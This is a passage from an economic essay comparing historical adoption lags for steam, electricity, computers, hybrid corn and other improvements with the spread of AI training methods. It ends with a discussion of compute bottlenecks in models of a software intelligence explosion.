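In the 1890s, manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors this way to turn about a mile of shafting. A factory with group drive could switch off a department that had no work, or put departments in separate wings. It typically burned 20 to 25% less coal than a factory with one steam engine. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

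The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that belts had filled. The machines also ran at steadier speeds, and a breakdown stopped only one of them. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

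Unit drive also cost more to install. A motor driving a group of machines needs only enough power for the group's average load plus a margin. Separate motors must each handle their own machine's maximum load, so their total capacity was often five to seven times as large. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. Several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models by 1904, and a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. Nobody collected full figures on the two systems, but Devine concludes that unit drive became more common than group drive only after the First World War. Electricity's share of drive capacity rose from 25% in 1909 to 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

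### Why owners of steam plant waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace of factory electrification before the 1920s largely to manufacturers' reluctance to scrap equipment that still worked. Because the owner has already paid for the old plant, replacing it is worthwhile only if the full cost of a new plant, including interest and depreciation, is below the old plant's running cost.

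Suppose a steam-powered factory spends $1.00 per unit of output on wages, fuel and repairs, and its old equipment has no resale value. Materials cost the same whatever the source of power, so the table leaves them out:

| Plant | Running cost per unit | Capital cost per unit | Cost that matters to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing steam plant | $1.00 | Already paid | $1.00 |
| New steam plant | $1.00 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
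| New electric plant, old layout | $0.90 | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| New electric plant, new layout with 25% more output | $0.72 | $0.16 | $0.88 |

With the old layout, a newcomer with no factory would choose electricity at $1.10 over steam at $1.20, but an owner whose steam plant cost $1.00 to run would keep it. If repairs raised that running cost by 2% a year, the owner would switch after about five years. With the new layout, the owner would do better to scrap the steam plant at once, but in 1900 few owners knew how to design such a factory or how much they would gain from it.

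Electricity spread fastest where companies were building new factories anyway. The investment boom of the 1920s let many of them build fully electric ones, often on a single floor.

Factories also depended on the electricity supply. In 1909, most factory motors ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. By 1919, most ran on electricity from utilities, which had cut their costs with large steam turbines. David and Wright add that utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which helped them combine into regional networks and raise capital. Utilities also taught their customers how to use electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free, since a factory that simply installed motors might see little improvement.

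The benefits then arrived quickly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, this measure of productivity grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was only part of the reason. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour efficiently. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other.

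### Steam had to improve first

Watt patented his engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
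| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

In 1830, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Water was often cheaper. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. This fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, mainly because engineers learned to run engines at much higher pressure. Cornish mines had used high-pressure steam since early in the century, but textile mills could use it economically only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. By mid-century, an engine needed 60% less coal than Watt's for the same work.

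Railways accounted for about two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of Britain's GDP. Investors built the network quickly once the technology was ready, so the need for expensive infrastructure did not always delay adoption by several decades.

Factories could adopt steam without a new layout because, as Devine points out, a steam engine could replace a water wheel and turn the same shafts. Most of the delay therefore came from the engine itself. Similarly, though over a much shorter period, developers spent years making mixture-of-experts models stable before they were worth using in large runs. In both cases, a lag measured from the invention includes the time it took to make the technology useful.

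Crafts' figures leave out indirect effects, such as factories moving closer together. He expects these effects were larger after 1850, so including them would probably not change the timing. The working paper puts steam's lag at about 80 years, while the published article, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt.

### Computers and the work of using them

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks people had expected too much. He uses estimates by Oliner and Sichel, who found that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990. That was half of the growth in those years and well above steam's contribution at any time. The contribution of these newer technologies rose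 to 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001.

The comparison favours computers because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines, though Crafts considers the effect small. So computers raised productivity fairly early, but total growth was slow enough to hide it.

Individual users could still take a long time to benefit. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied large American computer users, which around 1990 could replace their mainframes (large central computers) with networks of smaller, cheaper machines. Organisations with fairly simple or technical uses tended to switch early, while those running complicated business software, often custom-written, waited longer even though many stood to gain a lot.

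The price of the new machines was a small part of what such a business had to pay. It also had to rewrite its programs, move its data, retrain its staff and decide who would do which tasks. Computer manufacturers could not do this co-invention for their customers, because each customer had different programs and procedures. The need for co-invention also explains why adoption did not rise as sharply as hardware prices fell.

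### The productivity J-curve

Co-invention also distorts productivity statistics, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes. While companies are redesigning their work, they pay for an asset that national accounts mostly leave out, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the asset helps them produce more, and measured growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

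A hypothetical company has 100 employees and produces $20 million a year. For two years, 10 of them stop their normal work to redesign procedures around a new technology. Yearly output falls to $18 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%. If the redesign work is worth $2 million a year, the company is still producing as much as before. When the 10 return to their old jobs, output rises to $23 million. Measured output is then 28% above its low point but only 15% above where it started, and part of that 15% is a return on the $4 million of redesign work that nobody recorded.

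Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this reasoning to computers. They estimated that by the end of 2017, American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, once they included the unmeasured investment that went with hardware and software.

Nobody can observe most of this investment directly, so the estimate relies on investors' valuations of companies. The theory is also hard to test in the first few years, because productivity growth can look equally weak whether companies are building valuable new procedures or wasting money on a technology that doesn't help them.

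### How long countries took

Steam, electricity and computers are three famous cases in two rich countries. Comin and Hobijn looked for a general pattern in data from 1820 to 2003 on technologies such as railways, telephones, cars, aviation, electricity and personal computers.

Measuring an adoption lag requires the date when a country first used a technology. Many countries have no record of this, so researchers estimated it from the shape of the later data. Use of a technology usually grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the country with the steeper curve probably adopted later. From the tonnage of powered merchant ships, for example, the researchers estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor shipping in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent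 dates from 1788, so these lags range from 25 to 171 years.

The method gave plausible and precise results for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. In almost a third of the cases, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn dropped these. Their published 2010 article lowered the average lag from 47 years to 45. A few very long lags pull the average up, and the median in the 2008 draft was 35 years.

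Newer technologies spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in Comin and Hobijn's sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology than one invented a decade earlier. The data exaggerate this trend somewhat because they end in 2003. A technology invented in 1980 could not show a lag of more than 23 years, and countries that adopted it later are missing from the data. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, which had far longer to spread.

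These averages measure when a technology arrives but not how much people then use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports that over two centuries, the adoption lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology grew. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

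Even in a leading country, a new technology can arrive quickly and still take decades to come into wide use, as electric motors did in American factories. According to Devine, an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, only a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Electric motors took another 36 years to reach half of factory capacity.

### Which of these delays apply to AI?

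The historical delays had five main causes, and they affect a better training method much less than they affect the use of AI in the rest of the economy. The last two columns of the table are rough judgements:

| Cause of delay | Historical example | Better training method | Firms' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable capital | Steam plant that still worked | Weak, since most methods run on existing chips | Moderate, since AI has to work with old software and records |
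| Networks | Power stations and lines | Weak for the method, stronger for new data centres | Weak, since firms can rent models over the internet |
| Skills and reorganisation | Factory layouts, business software | Moderate, since engineers must adapt and test the method | Strong |
| Falling prices | Steam engines after 1830 | Weak, since a developer's next run needs some method anyway | Moderate |
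| Rules | Town-by-town regulation of utilities | Mostly weeks of safety checks | Varies greatly by industry |

Falling prices can delay adoption because buyers gain by waiting. A mill owner who bought a steam engine in 1870 paid about a third less per horsepower than one who bought in 1850, and got an engine that was cheaper to run. A firm may put off an expensive AI project if it expects next year's models to make it easier. But a developer gains little by waiting to adopt a better optimizer, because it may be out of date by the next training run.

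The replacement rule also works differently for a training method, because a developer that changes its optimizer keeps its chips and buildings. The closest equivalent to an old steam engine is a model the developer has already trained, or a half-finished training run. Developers replace their models every few months or years, while a factory owner might keep an engine for decades.

Most companies outside the AI industry are closer to the position of the factory owner in 1900. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms saying they use AI in a regular US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% after nearly five years. If it followed an S-curve instead, it would take about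 three and a half years.

Either would be fast by historical standards, since electric motors took about ten years to go from 25% to 53% of factory capacity. But the figures for motors measure how much of the work electricity did, while the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has a few employees who write emails with it. Many of the firms in the 22% may have only added AI to their existing way of working, like the Connecticut mill that put a motor on its old shaft.

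A better training method can reach a company almost immediately if the company already sends its customers' questions to a model over the internet. The developer can replace that model with a cheaper or more capable one, and the company may have to change only a line of code. A company that has not yet worked out which tasks to give to AI, or who should check the results, gains very little from the new model until it does.

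## Which past efficiency improvements most resemble a better training method?

A developer can usually adopt a new training method without replacing its equipment, so improvements to something an established industry already does, such as pumping water or growing corn, may be a better comparison than electrification. Industries have mostly adopted such improvements faster than factories adopted electric motors, but adoption still took years, even when the improvement was cheap to try or rivals shared their results.

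### Published results in the Cornish mines

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall needed steam engines to pump out water, and the coal for the engines had to come by sea from Wales. Engineers therefore cared a great deal about an engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. In 1772, the best of the older Newcomen engines had a duty of 9.45 million. James Watt's engine reached 18 million and later 26 million.

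*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how the mines moved from a patent monopoly to open sharing. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged a yearly fee equal to a third of the value of the coal their engine saved. If a mine burned 260 bushels with a Newcomen engine of 10 million duty, a Watt engine of 26 million would do the same work with 100. The fee would cost as much as another 53 bushels, so the mine would save 41% of its coal bill instead of 62%. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the patent to other engineers, which delayed a rival design by Jonathan Hornblower.

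After the patent expired in 1800, mine operators were content to stop paying the fee, and they neglected their engines for about a decade before progress resumed. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, later known as Lean's Engine Reporter, that gave each engine's design, operating procedures and duty. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and did not patent it, and his layout soon became standard.

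The engineer William Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, wrote in 1844 that changes made since 1821 had raised the average duty of engines from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. These gains are about 2.6% and 3.3% a year, far below any estimate for AI training. They came from many small changes that nobody could credit to a single inventor.

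Pole's figures also show how slowly the typical mine followed the best one. The average engine of 1844 was only slightly better than the best engine of 1821, even though any mine manager could read how the best engines worked. Part of this gap must come from old engines still running and from differences between mines, but publication alone did not bring everyone up to date.

Nuvolari gives several reasons why the mines shared their results. Engineers had no reliable theory of steam engines and had to extrapolate from existing designs, so it helped to have more designs published. Investors usually held shares in several mines and gained when the whole district improved. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so a good published result helped an engineer find the next job. People also remembered Watt's monopoly. Between 1750 and 1852, Cornish engineers took out only 14 of Britain's 873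 steam-engine patents, although Cornwall had the country's most active engineering community.

He credits this openness with markedly faster progress. The evidence fits his view but can't isolate the effect of sharing, because high-pressure steam arrived at about the same time as the journal. The fastest gains also came while copper mining was expanding and companies had money for new engines.

Nuvolari's *Open source software development* compares the Cornish engineers to programmers who share their code. The NanoGPT speedrun also resembles the engineers' sharing, because each record is published with its design and result. But Lean's journal covered full-size working engines, whereas the speedrun covers very small models. Public benchmarks do cover the largest models, but their developers often keep the training compute secret, so outsiders can't calculate the models' training efficiency,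 just as they couldn't calculate an engine's efficiency without knowing how much coal it burned.

### Trying a method on a small plot

Hybrid corn is a better example of how cheap trials help an improvement spread. Seed companies produce it by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than ordinary corn. Farmers can't save seed from the harvest, so they buy new seed every spring. Donald Jones developed the practical form of the method in 1917 and 1918, and companies began selling the seed in the 1920s.

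Iowa's farmers switched quickly to hybrid corn once good seed was available. Hybrids covered 0.7% of the state's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, call this extremely rapid compared with the adoption of other farming improvements. Even so, some farmers started using hybrid seed at least ten years before others.

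Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the adoption data for each state and smaller crop district. The share of land planted with hybrids at time t is

P = K/(1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, a sets the starting date, and b sets the speed. If the ceiling is 100%, the share rises from 12% to 88% in four years when b is 1 and in eight years when b is 0.5.

Griliches's own summary of the work, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), explains the differences in adoption speed mainly by profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but the same percentage gain is worth more on good land and on a large farm. At 20%, a farmer with 100 acres that yield 50 bushels each gains 1,000 bushels a year, while a farmer with 20 acres that yield 20 bushels each gains 80. Iowa, with its high yields, adopted hybrids faster than the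 South.

The same reasoning applies to training runs. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 saves about $167 million on a run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, but only $167,000 on one that would cost $1 million, which is less than half a year's pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI. A small developer may therefore have good reason to ignore a method until someone else has put it into free software.

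Farmers could limit their risk by starting small, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrids the first time. If a farmer used the new seed on a tenth of the land and it yielded 20% less than the old seed, the farm lost only 2% of its harvest. Griliches adds that people notice a large improvement sooner than a small one. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many plots, if the variation between plots is the same.

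Farmers could also learn from other people's trials. From the 1920s, volunteers in the Iowa Corn Yield Tests grew several varieties in adjacent plots, cultivated them the same way and reported the yields. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008) compiles 166 district results from 1926 to 1940. In all but two, the hybrids yielded at least 1% more on average than ordinary corn.

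These side-by-side plots resemble a test of a new optimizer against a baseline on the same data. Yields in the Iowa tests averaged about 80 bushels per acre when the state's average was about 40, so a farmer could not be sure of getting the same benefit on ordinary land. A developer likewise can't be sure that a method will work equally well in its own code.

Breeders also had to develop new hybrids for each region, because seed that suited Iowa could fail in a place with a different growing season or different pests. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948. For most of that delay, Alabama's farmers had no hybrid seed worth buying. Zhipu AI faced a smaller version of this problem when it had to adapt Muon to its own form of attention.

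Sutch doubts that profit explains the early adoption. He argues that the higher yields did not clearly make hybrids the better choice in 1936, and that Griliches's sources for the 15 to 20% advantage mostly covered later years. Sutch gives more credit to a publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. One hybrid then survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936 unusually well.

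The two accounts are easier to reconcile for the years after 1936, because Sutch agrees that later hybrids were much better. He also points out that farmers needed synthetic fertilizer and tractors as well as the new seed to get the full benefit, so switching to hybrid corn was somewhat more expensive than it first appeared.

Training methods have a bigger advantage over hybrid corn in the speed of trials than in their cost. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* reports that Iowa farmers took an average of seven years from hearing about hybrid corn to adopting it, even though trials were cheap. One reason may be that each trial took a growing season, so seven years allowed only seven trials. An AI researcher can run a small test in a day. Even if tests on larger models raised the average to two weeks per round, a developer that needed seven rounds would finish in 14 weeks.

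### What rivals know and when they act

A few large companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI, so the behaviour of industrial firms may be more relevant than that of farmers. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among large firms in four industries: coal, steel, brewing and railways. In a simple version of his model, if m of n firms use an innovation, the number of new adopters each year is

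φ × (m/n) × (n − m)

The number φ (phi) sets the speed of imitation. With ten firms and φ at 0.5, one existing user leads to 0.45 new adopters a year, and five lead to 1.25. Adoption speeds up as firms see others succeed, then slows as fewer firms are left to adopt. This produces the same S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to corn.

Mansfield found that half of the major firms had adopted an innovation after about eight years on average, though the time ranged from less than one year to 15. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a large investment relative to the firm's size. Training methods do well on both counts because they reduce one of a developer's largest expenses and most need little new equipment.

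Lack of information was probably not the main reason for those eight years. Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and learned the details of a new one within about a year. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes one way such knowledge could spread. Engineers have a strong incentive to ask colleagues at competing firms for specialised know-how, because much of it is never published.

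If rivals usually know how an innovation works within a year but half of them still lack it after eight, secrecy probably protects a company for only about a year, and most of the delay comes from deciding to adopt the innovation, paying for it and installing it. This inference is rough because the two studies covered different firms and decades.

A one-year lead matters more in AI than in brewing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer whose methods are all a year ahead gets as much from its chips as a rival with three times the compute. But AI developers may learn of each other's methods faster than the firms Mansfield studied did. Anthropic reportedly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks.

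*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports longer lags than Mansfield's, based on citations. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are probably longer because a citation appears only after a company has done further research of its own and published it. Citation data would not show a developer quietly using a rival's optimizer in its next model.

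### When a better process needs a new furnace

Steelmaking shows how much longer adoption can take when a better process needs new equipment. In the basic oxygen process, a jet of pure oxygen burns the excess carbon out of molten iron. A batch of steel takes about 40 minutes, compared with eight hours or more in the older open-hearth furnace. An Austrian company began using the process commercially in Linz in 1952, and McLouth, a fairly small American producer, followed in 1954. The largest American companies waited until the 1960s. By 1970, the process made about half of America's steel and about four fifths of Japan's.

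Like the owners of steam-powered factories, American companies had already paid for equipment that still worked. Japanese companies were expanding fast and needed new furnaces anyway, so they could choose the better process each time they built one.

Old furnaces explain only part of the delay, because American companies also built new open-hearth furnaces during the 1950s. The early oxygen furnaces were small and couldn't use as much scrap metal, which was plentiful in the United States. Some managers may also have misjudged the new process.

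For AI, the closest equivalent is training in a number format that runs fast only on new chips, such as 4-bit. The leading developers are more like the Japanese steelmakers, because they are adding new chips so quickly. If they stopped adding chips, such methods would spread much more slowly.

### Methods that are only code

Ordinary software algorithms can be adopted without building a furnace or waiting for a growing season, so in principle they could spread almost at once. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families improved little or not at all after the first algorithm, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a later algorithm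 no longer needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

The benefit also depends on how much data the user has:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

In one family of algorithms, which find the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain was 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million, so someone with a short list had little reason to switch programs. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and hybrid corn was worth most to farmers with a lot of good land.

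Sherry and Thompson recorded when researchers discovered each algorithm, not when programmers began to use it, so their data don't show how long adoption took. They do describe one algorithm that failed to spread, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990, which in theory multiplies very large matrices in fewer steps than earlier methods. They know of no working implementation of it or its successors, all of which have too much fixed overhead to be practical.

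An algorithm that takes 1,000 × n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only when n is above 1,000. If nobody has a problem that large, the first algorithm has no practical benefit. Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for the algorithm families where they could, and found that large multipliers like this 1,000 were rare. But those algorithms were better documented, and complicated ones may have larger multipliers.

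### Comparing the lags

The table compares these cases with electrification and AI training methods. Apart from the lags, most entries are rough judgements:

| Improvement | New capital | Infrastructure | Permits and legal limits | Cost of a trial | Adopters | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines | High for a new engine, low for adjustments | Little | Watt's patent until 1800 | High for a new engine | Mines in one district | About 20 years for the average engine to match the best |
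| Hybrid corn | Low at first, then tractors and fertilizer | Local seed breeding | Few | Low, but one season long | Many thousands of farms | 10 years from 0.7% to 99.5% of Iowa's corn |
| Twelve industrial innovations | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Large firms in four industries | About 8 years until half the firms used them |
| Oxygen steelmaking | High | Oxygen supply | Minor | High | Dozens of companies | About 18 years to half of American output |
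| Ordinary algorithms | None | None | Few | Very low | Very many programmers | Not measured |
| Factory electrification | High | Power stations and lines | Local rules for utilities | Moderate | Many thousands of factories | 36 years from first use to half of factory capacity |
| AI training methods | Usually none | Usually none | Mostly weeks of safety checks | Low in small models, very high at full scale | A few large developers, many small ones | Median of 9 months to a first large model, about 1 to 8 years to wide use |

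The nine-month figure measures the time to the first large model, while most of the historical figures measure how long an improvement took to reach half of an industry or more, so the two aren't directly comparable. Electricity's adoption also looks fast if measured by its first use in a factory.

Time to wide use is the fairer comparison. FlashAttention and rotary position embeddings took about one to two years to reach it, much less than hybrid corn or the average innovation in Mansfield's study. Mixture of experts was also mostly code, but it took seven or eight years, about as long as Mansfield's average. So already having the equipment makes fast adoption possible but doesn't guarantee it. The AI and historical lags both cover only improvements that succeeded.

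The comparison with AI is weakest in three respects. One is the small number of developers. Adoption among thousands of farmers follows a smooth curve because one farmer's decision hardly affects the total. If five companies do most of the frontier training, each company's decision moves adoption among them by 20 percentage points, and the curve may depend on when one company starts its next training run.

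OpenAI and Anthropic also have more reason to keep improvements secret than Cornish mine investors did, because they compete for the same customers. Cornish investors gained from improvements at a neighbouring mine if they owned shares in it. NVIDIA's position is closer to theirs, because it sells chips to many developers and benefits when those chips become more useful. This may be one reason it published its code for running Muon on thousands of chips.

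The biggest difference between adopting a new corn seed and adopting a new training method is the size of a single training run. A small plot is a fairly good sample of a whole field, but a small model is a poorer sample of a large one, because a method's gain can shrink with scale or training can become unstable. A farmer could also plant the new seed on a tenth of the land, then half, then all of it, while a developer usually has to commit a whole pretraining run to one optimizer and one architecture. Early tests of a training method are as cheap as planting a strip of corn, but using it in a full-size run is a large commitment made all at once, more like ordering a new steel furnace.

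## What do these delays imply for forecasts of AI progress?

A steady adoption lag makes AI capabilities arrive later, but it doesn't slow the rate of progress. If every improvement takes nine months to reach a large model, each generation of models uses ideas that are nine months old. Delays matter more in forecasts where AI systems speed up AI research, because training runs and safety checks may take as long as before even if the research takes only days.

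### What a lag costs in compute

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a developer whose methods are L years out of date needs g^L times as much compute to match one that is up to date:

| Lag | Extra compute if efficiency triples each year | Extra compute if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |
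| 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |

Muon and seven other methods took a median of nine months to reach their first large model. A developer that far behind might be able to buy 2.3 times as many chips, but few could buy 5.6 times as many.

Forecasters can easily count adoption delays twice. If the trend in released models suggests that some capability will arrive in early 2029, the forecaster shouldn't add another nine months, because those models already reflect the usual delays. But someone who extrapolates from research results, such as NanoGPT speedrun records, needs to add the time it takes for a method to reach a large training run.

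A change in the adoption lag temporarily changes the measured rate of progress. If efficiency triples each year and developers cut their lag from nine months to three over one year, released models become 5.2 times as efficient that year. Growth then returns to threefold a year, so a forecast based on that year alone would be much too optimistic.

### When only research gets faster

Suppose a developer spends six months on research, then three months on verification and training. If AI systems make the research ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 months and the whole cycle falls from 9 months to 3.6. The developer then completes cycles 2.5 times as fast:

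| Speed of research | Research, months | Verification and training, months | Whole cycle, months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 times | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 0.06 | 3 | 3.06 | 2.9 |
| Instant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Other delays also matter more as research gets faster. A six-week pause, like the one Anthropic took before pretraining new models, would add 17% to the nine-month cycle but 42% to the 3.6-month one.

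The table assumes that each cycle brings the same improvement. The developer could instead keep the nine-month schedule and put ten times as much research into each run, so that six months of work produced what used to take five years. The next model might be much better, depending on how quickly good ideas run out. But much of the benefit of better AI researchers would not come until that model was ready.

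### The software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research, assuming the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would improve the software further. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

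They illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes 1.5 times as many:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, growing threefold | Time, months | Papers needed, growing 1.5-fold | Time, months |
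|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed to double efficiency grows threefold with each doubling, progress gradually slows toward a stop. If it grows 1.5-fold, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the simple model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits before then, though nobody knows how far away they are.

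Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next two take 19 and 12 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41 and 55 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, so progress could be quite dramatic for a while even as it slows.

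Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. If both triple each year, r is 1. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These figures mostly leave out post-training and new capabilities, so they guess that r is between 1 and 4 when those are included. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had a growing supply of compute in the past but have a fixed supply in their scenario.

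In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho notes that some estimates of r assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. His own estimate of tenfold would roughly double r, if research effort grew at the same rate. But Ho also thinks these estimates overstate researchers' contribution, because much of the past gain came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs. He leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year.

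### Do better methods remove the bottlenecks?

Eth and Davidson consider whether an intelligence explosion might be held back by a shortage of compute for experiments or by the months it might take to train each new generation of models. They reply that with better methods, both experiments and training runs would need less compute. For example, a developer with a 30-fold efficiency gain could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model better.

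The table works this out for a two-month run, with the same chips throughout:

| Use of a 30-fold gain | Length of run | Effective compute of the new model | Full-size tests the developer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on a better model | 60 days | 30 times | Same as before |
| Split | 20 days | 10 times | 3 times as many |
| All on speed | 2 days | Same as before | 30 times as many |

So the reply works, but the developer has to give up some capability for the extra speed and tests. Developers have so far tended to prefer the more capable model. They might choose differently in an explosion, when a model that took two months to train could be out of date by the time it was finished.

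Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same point about experiments in a footnote. Suppose a developer has enough research compute for three experiments as large as its final training run. If efficiency doubles, it can match the old model's performance with half the compute, so it can run six experiments at that level. But the final run also reaches twice the effective compute, so an experiment at the new frontier takes as many FLOP as before, and the developer can still run only three.

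Smaller experiments are another way around the obstacle. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If every experiment could be that small, a developer could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, this is a one-time benefit that doesn't change whether progress explodes. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments. They could also save compute by catching bugs before an experiment started or stopping it once the result was clear, but these savings probably have limits as well.

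Training runs are harder to shorten when efficiency gains depend on scale. When the developer splits its 30-fold gain, the new run uses a third as many FLOP as the old one. If the new methods are only 20 times as efficient at that smaller scale, the model's effective compute rises 6.7-fold instead of tenfold.

Some steps don't get shorter when training needs less compute. Suppose the three months in the earlier cycle consist of two months of training and one month of safety checks and other fixed work. With research ten times as fast and training three times as fast, the cycle takes 2.3 months, a speed-up of about 4. Making training 30 times as fast raises this only to 5.4. As long as the fixed work takes a month, the speed-up can't exceed 9.

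Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This is plausible for training itself, since AI researchers could also work on shorter post-training or on the software around a model. But they would have to speed up every other step too for the cycle to keep getting shorter.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

The answer depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and compute. If it is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits how much they can achieve. The table assumes that both contribute equally at first, that compute then stays fixed, and that the number of equally good researchers grows:

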